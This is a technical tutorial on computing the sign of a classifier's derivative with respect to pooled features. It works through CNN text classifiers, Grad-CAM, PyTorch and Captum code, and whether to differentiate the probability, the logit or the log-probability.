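# Using derivatives to tell whether a learned feature raises or lowers a classifier's prediction

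## Classifiers, pooled features and derivatives

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Such a network turns its input into learned features, each a number that grows when some pattern is present, and uses them to compute a probability for every class. Because the patterns come from training rather than from a programmer, a feature's effect on the prediction has to be worked out afterwards. One way is to take a derivative, which measures how fast the probability of a class changes as one feature grows a little and the others stay fixed. Slightly more of the feature would raise the probability if the derivative is positive and lower it if the derivative is negative.

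### From a sentence to a probability

The convolutional text classifier is easy to follow because it is small and its features correspond to short phrases. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described a simple version with a single layer of filters. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, examined how such networks reach their predictions. As an illustration, they trained a very small one, with ten filters, to classify Amazon reviews of electronic products as positive or negative. One reviewer complained that the product "sucked", that its lights "did n't work" and that it was "overall a bad product".

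The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words used in similar ways. Jacovi and colleagues used 50 numbers per word, and Kim used 300. The network then slides filters along the review. A filter is a set of weights that spans a few neighbouring words, three in this example. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers of the words underneath and adds up the products. The result is an activation, the number that a unit of the network outputs for a given input. For one of the ten filters, the words "did", "n't" and "work" contribute 1.21, 0.97 and 2.65, so its activation at that position is 4.83 (leaving aside the bias, a constant that some networks add). A filter's activations at all positions make up its feature map.

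A feature map is about as long as the text, but the rest of the network needs an input of constant size. Max pooling solves this by keeping only the largest value in each map; as *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) puts it, max pooling "extracts a scalar from each feature map". This value is the pooled activation, here 4.83. The network also applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Kim applied it before pooling and Jacovi and colleagues applied it after, but the result is the same because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers.

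Max pooling always returns a value, even when nothing in the text matches. In a positive review of a product that "fits perfectly", the same filter reached its maximum on "looking and offers", with an activation of only 1.22. Jacovi and colleagues call phrases like this accidental, since they get through pooling only because no other phrase scored higher.

All ten pooled activations then enter a fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of every input. Its outputs are the logits, one unbounded score per class: say 3 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one,

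$$P_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Logits of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A network with a single yes-or-no output uses the sigmoid instead, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns a logit of 0 into 0.5 and a logit of 2 into 0.88. The two functions agree here for a reason: with two classes, softmax is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits.

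Image networks work similarly, except that filters slide over a picture in two directions and each feature map is a grid. Many also pool differently. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling, which takes the mean of each map, and used one map per class so that the averages could go straight into the softmax. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) put a layer of weights between the averages and the softmax. Its versions of two well-known image networks have 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 positions, average each map to one number, and compute the logits of 1,000 classes as weighted sums of the averages.

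The choice of pooling changes what "more of the feature" means. Suppose that a map of 196 positions holds 9.8 in one place and zero everywhere else. Its maximum is 9.8 and its mean is 0.05, so the feature counts as strongly present under max pooling but barely registers under average pooling unless the pattern fills more of the picture. Zhou and colleagues argued that average pooling therefore trains a network to respond to the whole extent of an object, whereas max pooling trains it to find one distinctive part. When they trained the same network both ways, the two versions classified images nearly equally well. The correct class was missing from the top five guesses for 13.2% of images with average pooling and 13.9% with max pooling. The network with average pooling was somewhat better at locating the object, with an error of 43.0% against 45.3%.

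### What the derivative is for

For the simplest text classifier, nobody needs a derivative to see how a feature moves a logit. A single weight joins each pooled activation to each logit, and Jacovi and colleagues just read it off: they assign a filter to the class for which its weight is largest. But many classifiers have a hidden layer between the pooled activations and the logits, with ReLUs or other bends in it, and then no single weight holds the answer. Jacovi and colleagues note that the question becomes "significantly harder" in that case and list gradient-based methods among the possible ways to attack it. (A gradient is a list of partial derivatives.)

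The question itself is narrow. Keep the trained weights fixed, take one input, and keep all of its pooled activations fixed except that of feature $k$, written $a_k$. Does a slight increase in $a_k$ raise or lower the probability of class $c$? The answer is the sign of the partial derivative

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial a_k},$$

the rate at which $P_c$ changes with $a_k$ alone. Partial derivatives can depend on the values of the variables that stay fixed. If a score is $3a - ab$, its partial derivative with respect to $a$ is $3 - b$, which is 2 when $b$ is 1 and −1 when $b$ is 4. So the same feature can push the same class up in one input and down in another.

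Training also uses derivatives, but with respect to the weights, which it then adjusts. Here the weights stay fixed, and the derivatives are with respect to the features. Backpropagation computes both kinds by starting at the output and multiplying rates of change as it works backward. For example, if the probability rises by 0.1 per unit of the logit, and the logit rises by 3 per unit of the feature, then the probability rises by 0.3 per unit of the feature.

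Whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction is easily confused with what the feature detects. *Predicting Legal Proceedings Status* (2020), which describes a text network for court cases, covers the two under separate headings, one on what the filters detect and one on how their features relate to the classes. (For the latter it plots how the predicted probability changes on average as one feature varies, instead of taking derivatives.) The distinction matters because the phrases a filter detects can mislead readers about its effect on the prediction. In a network that Jacovi and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, one filter responded to phrases such as "was super intriguing" and also to phrases that begin with "go wrong". Someone who saw only the second group would guess that the filter counts towards a negative verdict, but it counts towards a positive one, because Yelp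 reviewers overwhelmingly write "go wrong" after "can't" or "won't".

A feature can have a clear direction but hardly any effect on the prediction. Jacovi and colleagues looked for a threshold for each filter in a movie-review network, below which the filter's pooled value carries little information about the prediction, and set everything under the threshold to zero. This removed roughly 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its activations without harm to the network. That filter still has its largest weight for one class, and a derivative with respect to its activation would still have a sign.

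### Where the method comes from

Researchers differentiated small networks long before deep learning, often for other purposes. In 1995 Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, used the partial derivatives of a network's output with respect to its inputs to choose between networks. They reasoned that a network whose output jumps when an input changes slightly has probably fitted the noise in its data. They trained a network 50 times from random starting weights on each of four curve-fitting tasks and compared its sensitivity with its error on data held back from training. The correlation between the sum of squared derivatives and that error ranged from 0.09 on one task to 0.87 on another. Their own index, which added second derivatives, correlated more strongly, from 0.66 to 0.96, though they admitted that they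 had run too few experiments to claim a general rule. The sum of squared derivatives doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, because squaring a derivative removes its sign.

Work in ecology extended the use of derivatives to explanation. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven methods, including partial derivatives, for explaining networks that already predicted well. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), who present *NeuralSens*, a software package for this kind of analysis, cite as an advantage that derivatives give both the magnitude and the sign of each input's contribution. They also warn that users should first put the inputs on a common scale, because the size of a derivative depends on the variable's units. The sign does not depend on the units. For example, measuring a length in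 metres instead of centimetres makes the derivative a hundred times larger but does not change its sign.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented an influential method for large image networks, the class saliency map, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass and displayed the results as an image, where bright spots mark the pixels that affect the score most. They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. The map shows absolute values, so it also discards the sign. This was sensible for pixels, since a positive derivative would be hard to interpret when a brighter pixel is not more of anything in particular.

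At a hidden layer, the sign of a derivative can be assigned to a learned feature. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) differentiated the class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and averaged the derivatives over each map, which gives one signed weight per feature. They multiplied the maps by these weights, added them up and kept only the positive part, to highlight regions that support the class. Reversing the sign of the derivatives highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In networks like Zhou and colleagues', where the averages of the feature maps feed the output layer directly, the Grad-CAM weights equal the output weights up to a constant factor, so they can be read off without differentiating.

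*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) applied the idea to text classifiers and addressed a question very close to this report's. Its method, Grad-CAM-Text, takes the partial derivative of a class's output with respect to each pooled activation, discards the negative derivatives, and multiplies each remaining one by its activation to find the phrases that support the class. Keeping the negative derivatives instead finds the phrases that count against it.

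### Why ask at the pooled layer

One could differentiate with respect to the word vectors, the full feature maps or any hidden unit, but pooled activations have the advantage of being few. Kim's network has 100 filters for each of three window lengths (three, four and five words). For a 20-word sentence, the word vectors hold 6,000 numbers and the feature maps 5,100, while the pooled layer holds 300. In the image networks of Zhou and colleagues, pooling reduces about 200,000 values to 1,024. All the evidence that reaches the classes passes through the pooled activations, so leaving out the layers below does not miss another path to the prediction.

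Each pooled feature also has one value per input, whatever the length of the text, so one can compute its derivative on thousands of reviews and count how often it is positive. Positions in the feature maps can't be compared across reviews in this way, because position 7 holds a different part of the sentence in every review, and under max pooling the derivative is zero at every position except the one with the largest activation.

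One can trace a pooled activation back to the input. Max pooling leads to a single phrase, such as "did n't work" with its activation of 4.83, and average pooling leads to a map of the regions that contributed. A derivative at this layer is therefore about something a person can inspect. The inspection needs some care, because Jacovi and colleagues found that one filter often responds to several unrelated families of phrases. The derivative cannot separate these families, since the layers above receive only the activation's value. An activation of 4 from "super intriguing" has the same effect on the prediction as a 4 from "go wrong" if the other pooled activations are the same.

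## Computing the derivative at the pooled layer

For a classifier with a yes-or-no output, let $h_k$ be the pooled activation of feature $k$ (the $a_k$ of the earlier formula), $z$ the logit and $p = \sigma(z)$ the probability. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_k} = \frac{dp}{dz}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_k} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_k}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. Differentiating $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives $e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z})^2$, which is $p$ times $1-p$, since $1-p = e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z})$. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. It is always positive, so the probability derivative has the same sign as $\partial z/\partial h_k$, the slope of the logit.

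### Adding up the paths

If a single linear layer connects the pooled activations to the logit, then $z = b + \sum_k w_k h_k$, and the derivative of the logit with respect to $h_k$ is the weight $w_k$. Increasing $h_k$ therefore raises the probability on every input if $w_k$ is positive and lowers it if $w_k$ is negative.

A hidden layer changes this. Suppose that the pooled activations first enter hidden units $u_j$, each with a ReLU, and that the logit is a weighted sum of those units:

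$$u_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k W_{jk}h_k + b_j\Big), \qquad z = c + \sum_j v_j u_j.$$

A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where its input is negative. A hidden unit with a positive input is active: it passes small changes on at full size. An inactive unit passes on nothing. The slope of the logit is therefore a sum over the active units only,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_k} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} v_j W_{jk}.$$

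Each term in the sum is the weight from feature $k$ to a hidden unit times the weight from that unit to the logit. The weights are fixed, but the set of active units depends on the input, so the derivative does too. The biases $b_j$ do not appear in the sum, but they help determine which units are active.

With more hidden layers, a path goes through one unit in each layer and contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, as noted in the tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. For example, 300 features and three hidden layers of 100 units give 300 million paths. Backpropagation computes the same total without listing the paths, using about 50,000 multiplications for all 300 features together.

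As long as the same units stay active, the logit of such a network is exactly a weighted sum of the pooled activations plus a constant, and the derivative with respect to each activation is its weight in that sum. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their Grad-CAM weights as a "partial linearization" of the layers above.

### A network to work by hand

The following network has three pooled features and two hidden units:

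$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 2), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_3 - 1), \qquad z = 2u_1 - 1.5u_2.$$

Four paths connect the features to the logit. Feature 1 reaches it through $u_1$, with a product of 2. Feature 3 reaches it through $u_2$, with a product of −1.5. Feature 2 reaches it through both hidden units, with a positive product on one path and a negative product on the other.

Input A has pooled activations (2, 1, 1). The first hidden unit receives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and the second 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so both are active and all four paths are open. The logit is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and its slopes are 2 for feature 1, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for feature 2, and −1.5 for feature 3. The probability is 0.622, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.235. Multiplying the logit slopes by this factor gives the probability slopes.

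Input B differs only in feature 1, which falls from 2 to 0.5. The first hidden unit now receives 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5, so it is inactive and both paths through it contribute zero to the derivative.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | (2, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) |
| Hidden units $(u_1, u_2)$ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Logit $z$ | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability $p$ | 0.622 | 0.182 |
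| Sigmoid slope $p(1-p)$ | 0.235 | 0.149 |
| Logit slopes | (2, 0.5, −1.5) | (0, −1.5, −1.5) |
| Probability slopes | (0.470, 0.118, −0.353) | (0, −0.224, −0.224) |

Feature 2 has a value of 1 in both A and B, but it raises the probability in A and lowers it in B because only its negative path is open in B.

A finite difference can confirm any of these slopes by changing one activation slightly and dividing the resulting change in the probability by the size of the step. Feature 2 in input A is the best one to test, since its slope combines two paths. Raising $h_2$ from 1 to 1.01 raises both hidden units to 1.01 and the logit to 0.505. The probability rises by 0.00117, from 0.62246 to 0.62363. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.117, close to the 0.1175 that the chain rule gives before rounding. The small gap comes from the curve of the sigmoid, and stepping in both directions removes nearly all of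 it. The probability at $h_2 = 0.99$ is 0.62128, and the difference between the probabilities at 1.01 and 0.99, divided by 0.02, is 0.1175.

The step should be small enough that no hidden unit switches on or off within it, but not too small. A step of one millionth would change the probability by about 0.0000001, which is close to the smallest difference that single-precision numbers can represent near 0.6.

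### Doing it in code

Libraries with automatic differentiation record the operations of a network as it runs and then apply the chain rule backwards through the record. For this job only the part of the network above the pooled layer has to be on the record. In PyTorch, with a model that consists of a lower part called `features` and an upper part called `head`, the whole procedure is short:

```
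model.eval()                          # dropout off, batch statistics fixed
with torch.no_grad():
    h = model.features(x)             # pooled activations, one row per input
h.requires_grad_(True)                # start recording here
p = torch.sigmoid(model.head(h))      # one probability per input
slopes = torch.autograd.grad(p.sum(), h)[0]    # same shape as h
```

The first line switches the model to evaluation mode because some layers behave differently in training. During training, dropout sets a random part of the activations to zero, and a removed feature gets a derivative of zero whatever its weights are. Batch normalisation rescales activations using the mean and spread of the inputs in the same batch. Evaluation mode turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use stored statistics instead. The quick-start example of Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, also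 switches the model to evaluation mode before it computes anything.

PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* warns that evaluation mode does not turn off derivatives, though its name leads some users to think it does. No-grad mode and the stricter inference mode do turn them off, and many scripts that evaluate a model use one of these. The code above runs the lower part in no-grad mode to save memory and leaves that mode before running the upper part. Inference mode would not work there, because later computations that need derivatives cannot use tensors (arrays of numbers) created in that mode, according to PyTorch's *inference_mode* page. Entering inference mode also does not switch the model to evaluation mode.

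#### Many inputs at once

The last line of the code sums the probabilities of all inputs in the batch before differentiating. Each row of the result still contains the slopes of one input alone, because the probability of input B does not depend on the pooled activations of input A and so has zero derivative with respect to them. TorchCAM, a library for Grad-CAM and similar methods, also sums the class score over the batch before a single backward pass.

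The trick fails if anything in the upper part lets one input affect another, as batch normalisation does in training mode. One can test for this by comparing an input's slopes when it is processed alone with its slopes when it is part of a batch. For the worked network, a correct script that receives A and B together returns the two rows of probability slopes in the table. If the script takes the mean of the probabilities instead of the sum, every slope is half as large because there are two inputs. The signs stay the same, but the sizes then depend on the batch size.

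Some users run one input at a time to be safe, which is slow. In the PyTorch forum thread *Per-sample gradients w.r.t the output of a layer*, fy-meng asked for a faster way, and the reply recommended `torch.func.vmap`, which applies a computation to every item in a batch. When there is only one score per input, summing the scores across the batch is simpler. A classifier with many classes needs a separate backward pass for each class whose slopes are needed. PyTorch normally discards its record of the computation after the first pass, so every pass except the last needs `retain_graph=True`.

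#### Models that do not split neatly

Many models are not split into two parts, so the usual way to get a layer's output is a hook, a function that the library calls whenever that layer runs and that can store the output. Calling `retain_grad()` on the stored tensor and then `backward()` on the score puts the derivative in the tensor's `.grad` field. `backward()` adds to whatever the field already contains, so a second call for the same tensor gives the sum of two results unless the field is cleared first. PyTorch's `torch.autograd.grad`, the function in the code above, returns the derivative directly and does not change the field.

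A hook can only attach to a separate module, and max pooling is often just a function call. In that case, a hook on the first fully connected layer can read the pooled vector as that layer's input, provided that nothing but dropout comes in between and the model is in evaluation mode.

Captum can do all this without hand-written hooks. Captum's *Layer Attribution* page lists several tools, of which `LayerGradientXActivation` is the right one with a setting changed:

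```
def probability(x):
    return torch.sigmoid(model(x)).squeeze(1)

tool = LayerGradientXActivation(probability, model.fc1,
                                multiply_by_inputs=False)
slopes = tool.attribute(x, attribute_to_layer_input=True)
```

Here `fc1` is the first fully connected layer, and `attribute_to_layer_input=True` selects that layer's input instead of its output. By default, the tool multiplies each derivative by the activation. That product is zero for every absent feature, even one that would have a strong effect if it appeared. According to Captum's source code, setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` returns the derivative by itself.

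Two related tools are easy to pick by mistake. `LayerGradCam` sums its results over all features by default, so it returns a map of positions rather than a separate value for each feature. `NeuronGradient`, on Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page, differentiates a unit with respect to the network's inputs. It would measure how the words or pixels change a pooled feature, which involves only the part of the network below the pooled layer.

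Borrowed code is worth checking for sign errors. A fragment that a user found online and posted in the forum thread *Gradient of activation array* feeds stored activations into the upper part of a network, much like the code above, but puts a minus sign in front of the derivative. Using it for this purpose would label every promoting feature as suppressing and every suppressing feature as promoting. Comparing one derivative with a finite difference would reveal the mistake.

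### Before or after the ReLU

In networks that apply a ReLU after max pooling, "pooled activation" could mean either the ReLU's input or its output. For an active feature, the derivative of the prediction is the same with respect to either one, because the ReLU has slope 1 there. For an inactive feature, the slope is 0, so the derivative with respect to the input is zero even though the derivative with respect to the output can be nonzero.

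Suppose the network in the worked example receives $h = (2, 1.5, 0)$, and feature 3 is zero because its value before the ReLU was −0.4. The second hidden unit receives 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5 and is active, so the logit slope with respect to $h_3$ is −1.5. The slope with respect to the value before the ReLU is 0, since raising −0.4 slightly leaves the ReLU's output at zero. Both derivatives are correct, but only the first describes what would happen if the feature began to appear in the input, because the second describes a change too small to make it appear.

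It is better to take the derivative with respect to the value after the ReLU, which is the input to the first fully connected layer. The derivative with respect to the value before the ReLU would be zero for every absent feature, and in a text classifier most features may be absent from any one sentence. If the ReLU overwrites its input to save memory, a variable that stored the value before the ReLU will hold the value after it once the network has run, which can be confusing.

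A ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, because its slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. For convex functions such as the ReLU, PyTorch's convention is to use the smallest slope (in absolute value) of any line that touches the function at that point without rising above it, which here is 0. In the worked network, $h = (2, 1, 0)$ gives the second hidden unit an input of exactly 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. PyTorch therefore returns a slope of 0 for feature 3, even though any increase in $h_3$ would lower the logit by 1.5 per unit. For feature 2 it returns 2, while the slope for an increase is only 0.5. Exact zeros are easy to produce with the example's round numbers, but they are rare in a trained network unless a hidden unit has no bias and all the features that feed it are absent.

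### Through the pooling

The backward pass can also continue below the pooled layer into the feature maps, where the type of pooling determines how the derivative is distributed. Max pooling passes all of it to the position with the largest activation, because a slight change at any other position doesn't change the maximum. Average pooling over $Z$ positions passes $1/Z$ of it to each position.

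Feature 1 in input A has a pooled activation of 2 and a probability slope of 0.470. If its feature map is (0.5, 2, 1, 0.3, 0) and the network uses max pooling, the slopes at the five positions are (0, 0.470, 0, 0, 0). If the map is (1, 5, 2, 2, 0) and the network uses average pooling, the pooled activation is again 2, but the slope is 0.094 at every position, including the last one, where the feature is absent. The slopes over the map add up to 0.470 in both cases. The size of a slope below the pooled layer therefore partly reflects the pooling method and the length of the map, neither of which affects the slope at the pooled layer.

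Ties are another reason to stop at the pooled layer. If a review contains the same three words twice, a filter of width three has the same activation at both places, and both may be the maximum. PyTorch's `torch.max` gives the whole derivative to one of the tied positions when taking the maximum along one axis, but splits it evenly when taking the maximum over the whole tensor. `amax` always splits it evenly. For two values tied at 1, an example in the forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1* gets (0.5, 0.5) from `torch.max` and (1, 0) from Python's `max`. So with a tie, the derivatives with respect to the feature map can depend on the implementation, but the derivative with respect to the pooled activation doesn't, because computing it doesn't require differentiating the maximum.

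#### Grad-CAM's weight for a feature

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps, so its weights need a conversion before anyone can compare them with slopes at the pooled layer. For feature map $k$, with values $A^k_{ij}$ at $Z$ positions, Selvaraju and colleagues define the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $y$ is the class score before the softmax, that is, the logit. If the network pools by averaging, then $h_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$, and the derivative at every position is $\frac{1}{Z}\,\partial y/\partial h_k$. Adding up $Z$ equal terms gives $\partial y/\partial h_k$, and the $1/Z$ in front of the sum remains:

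$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_k}.$$

The derivative at the pooled unit is therefore $Z$ times the Grad-CAM weight. On maps of 14 by 14 positions, $Z$ is 196, so a logit derivative of 2 corresponds to a Grad-CAM weight of about 0.010. Selvaraju and colleagues derive this factor for networks in which the averages go straight to the output layer. The same derivation works with hidden layers between the averages and the output, as long as the feature maps affect the score only through the averages.

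The factor is positive and the same for all maps in a layer, so it changes neither the sign of a feature's effect nor the ranking of features within the layer. It doesn't affect the heatmaps either, because Grad-CAM rescales them for display. It does affect comparisons of weights between maps of different dimensions. On 7 by 7 maps, the same logit slope of 2 gives a weight of 0.041, four times as large as on 14 by 14 maps.

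Some image networks, such as VGG, feed their last feature maps into fully connected layers without pooling each map to one number. In these networks, $Z\alpha_k$ is the rate at which the score changes when all positions of map $k$ rise together by the same amount. The slopes at individual positions can differ in sign. If a feature raises the score in the left half of the picture and lowers it equally in the right half, its Grad-CAM weight is zero, even though the feature affects the score in both halves.

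## Choosing the score to differentiate: probability, logit or difference of logits

The code above differentiates the probability. Grad-CAM differentiates a logit instead, and other methods differentiate the log probability or the difference between two logits. For a yes-or-no classifier with a single logit, this choice affects the size of the derivative but never its sign. With three or more classes, it can also change the sign.

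### Yes-or-no classifiers

With a single logit $z$, the probability slope is the logit slope times the positive factor $p(1-p)$, as derived earlier. Dividing it by $p$ gives the slope of the logarithm of the probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h_k}=(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_k}.$$

The factor $1-p$ is positive too, so all three slopes have the same sign. Solving $p=\sigma(z)$ for $z$ gives $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the logit is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no".

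Some yes-or-no classifiers have two logits and a softmax. The softmax probability of "yes" is the sigmoid of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, so everything above still holds with that difference in place of $z$, but not with either logit alone. If one more unit of a feature raises the "yes" logit by 1 and the "no" logit by 3, the probability of "yes" falls even though the "yes" logit rises.

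The sizes of the slopes depend heavily on how confident the classifier is. For a feature that raises the logit by 1 per unit, they are:

| Logit $z$ | Probability $p$ | Slope of $p$ | Slope of $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The slope of the probability with respect to the feature is about 100 times smaller at a logit of 6 than at a logit of 0, even when the feature changes the logit at the same rate in both cases. The slope of the log-probability also shrinks when $p$ is close to 1, but not when $p$ is close to 0.

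The probability's tiny slope at a logit of 6 is correct, since a probability of 0.9975 has almost no room to rise. But the slope is a poor guide to the effect of a large decrease in the feature. If the logit keeps falling by 1 per unit, lowering the feature by 6 units reduces the probability by almost 0.5, to 0.5, while multiplying the slope by 6 gives a predicted drop of only 0.015. This error comes from saturation at the output. Hidden units can saturate too, and choosing a different score doesn't fix that.

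For a single input, the factors $p(1-p)$ and $1-p$ are the same for every feature, so the choice of score doesn't affect which features look strongest. For input A of the worked network, the log-probability slopes are 0.755, 0.189 and −0.566, in the same proportions as the logit and probability slopes given earlier. The choice of score can, however, change which feature looks stronger when the features are compared across inputs. A feature with a logit slope of 2 has a probability slope of 0.005 on an input with a logit of 6, while a feature with a logit slope of 0.1 has a probability slope of 0.025 on an input with a logit of 0.

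When the classifier is extremely confident, rounding can erase the sign of the probability's derivative. In single precision, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so $p(1-p)$ and every derivative of the probability come out as exactly 0. Differentiating the logit $z$ avoids this, and in a yes-or-no classifier it gives the same sign as the probability's derivative would without rounding.

### Three or more classes

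Write $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ for its softmax probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_c = z_c-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term is $\sum_j e^{z_j}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h_k}$ divided by $\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the average of the logit slopes with each class weighted by its probability. Multiplying the slope of $\log p_c$ by $p_c$ then gives the slope of the probability:

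$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_k}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_k}-\sum_j p_j\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h_k}\right).$$

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, derive a formula of the same form for a classifier whose logits are sums of power laws. They explain that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on the logits of all classes, so a positive effect on the class's own logit isn't enough.

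Suppose a feature has logit slopes of 1, 2 and 0 for three classes. On input X, the classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the probability-weighted average of the slopes is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2. The probability slope for class 1 is 0.6 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.12. More of the feature makes class 1 less likely even though its logit rises, because the logit of class 2 rises faster. On input Y, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so the average is 0.8 and the probability slope for class 1 is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.12. The sign changes, although class 1 is equally probable on both inputs, because the remaining probability is split differently between the other two classes.

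This can happen even in the simplest text classifier, where a single linear layer joins the pooled activations to the logits. With fixed weights of 1, 2 and 0, the feature promotes class 1 on some inputs and suppresses it on others. The class with the largest weight always gains probability, because its weight is above any average of the weights, and the class with the smallest weight always loses it. The direction can vary with the input only for the classes in between. Jacovi and colleagues assign a filter to the class with its largest weight, so they pick a class that the filter promotes on every input. For any other class, the sign of the weight may not match the filter's effect on the probability.

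One can also write the probability slope as a sum of comparisons between class $c$ and each of its rivals:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_k}=\sum_{j\neq c}p_c\,p_j\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_k}-\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h_k}\right).$$

For class 1 on input X, the comparison with class 2 contributes 0.6 × 0.3 × (1 − 2) = −0.18 and the comparison with class 3 contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × (1 − 0) = +0.06. Similarly, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap computed from the probability combines the differences between the target class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes.

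### The problem with a single logit

Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^t$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same even if $t$ varies from input to input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding any function of the input to all the logits leaves every prediction and the training loss unchanged, but adds the derivative of that function to every logit slope. One can therefore give the slope of a single logit any value without changing what the classifier predicts.

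Subtracting $3h_k$ from all three logits in the example above changes the logit slopes from (1, 2, 0) to (−2, −1, −3). The feature now lowers the logit for class 1 instead of raising it, although the class probabilities are unchanged for every input. The probability slope for class 1 on input X is 0.6 × (−2 + 1.8) = −0.12, as before.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, describe an extreme case in which a feature raises all logits at the same rate. The feature doesn't change any probability, but the slope of a single logit can be arbitrarily large. Ranking features by logit slope could therefore put one with no effect on the probabilities at the top.

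*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with differentiating a logit on VGG19, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The paper alters the network by summing the activations of all feature maps at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10 and adding the result to every logit. In a photograph with a soccer ball, Grad-CAM on the "soccer ball" logit highlighted the ball in the original network but the top left corner in the altered one. It highlighted the same corner for the "maze" logit, and also in a picture of a dog. The heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added connection, because the loss does not depend on it.

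This tampering was deliberate, so it shows that the problem is possible, not that it is common. But ordinary training also leaves the shared part of the logits undetermined. Softmax classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_c$ for the correct class $c$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so in a network with a linear output layer, plain gradient descent never changes the average of the weights from one unit to all the classes. That average keeps its random starting value unless training also includes a penalty that shrinks the weights. With many classes, the average is usually small, and differentiating a single logit then does little harm.

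The arbitrary offset in a raw logit can be large. GPT-2, an early language model, is in effect a classifier that chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of about 50,000. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among the units of each lower layer in turn, would then mostly explain this offset. According to the same paper, the target's logit and probability can also change in opposite directions.

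Srinivas and Fleuret found it puzzling that logit gradients usually look sensible, since nothing in the predictions requires them to. They propose that the logits also act as a rough model of what inputs of each class look like. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that improved or worsened this implicit model. They then used each version's logit gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value and measured how accurate the classifier remained. Gradients from the versions with the better implicit model identified unimportant pixels more reliably, even when every version's choices were tested on the same standard network. If this is right, a logit gradient partly reflects what makes an input typical of a class, which differs from what makes the network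 prefer that class to others. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients.

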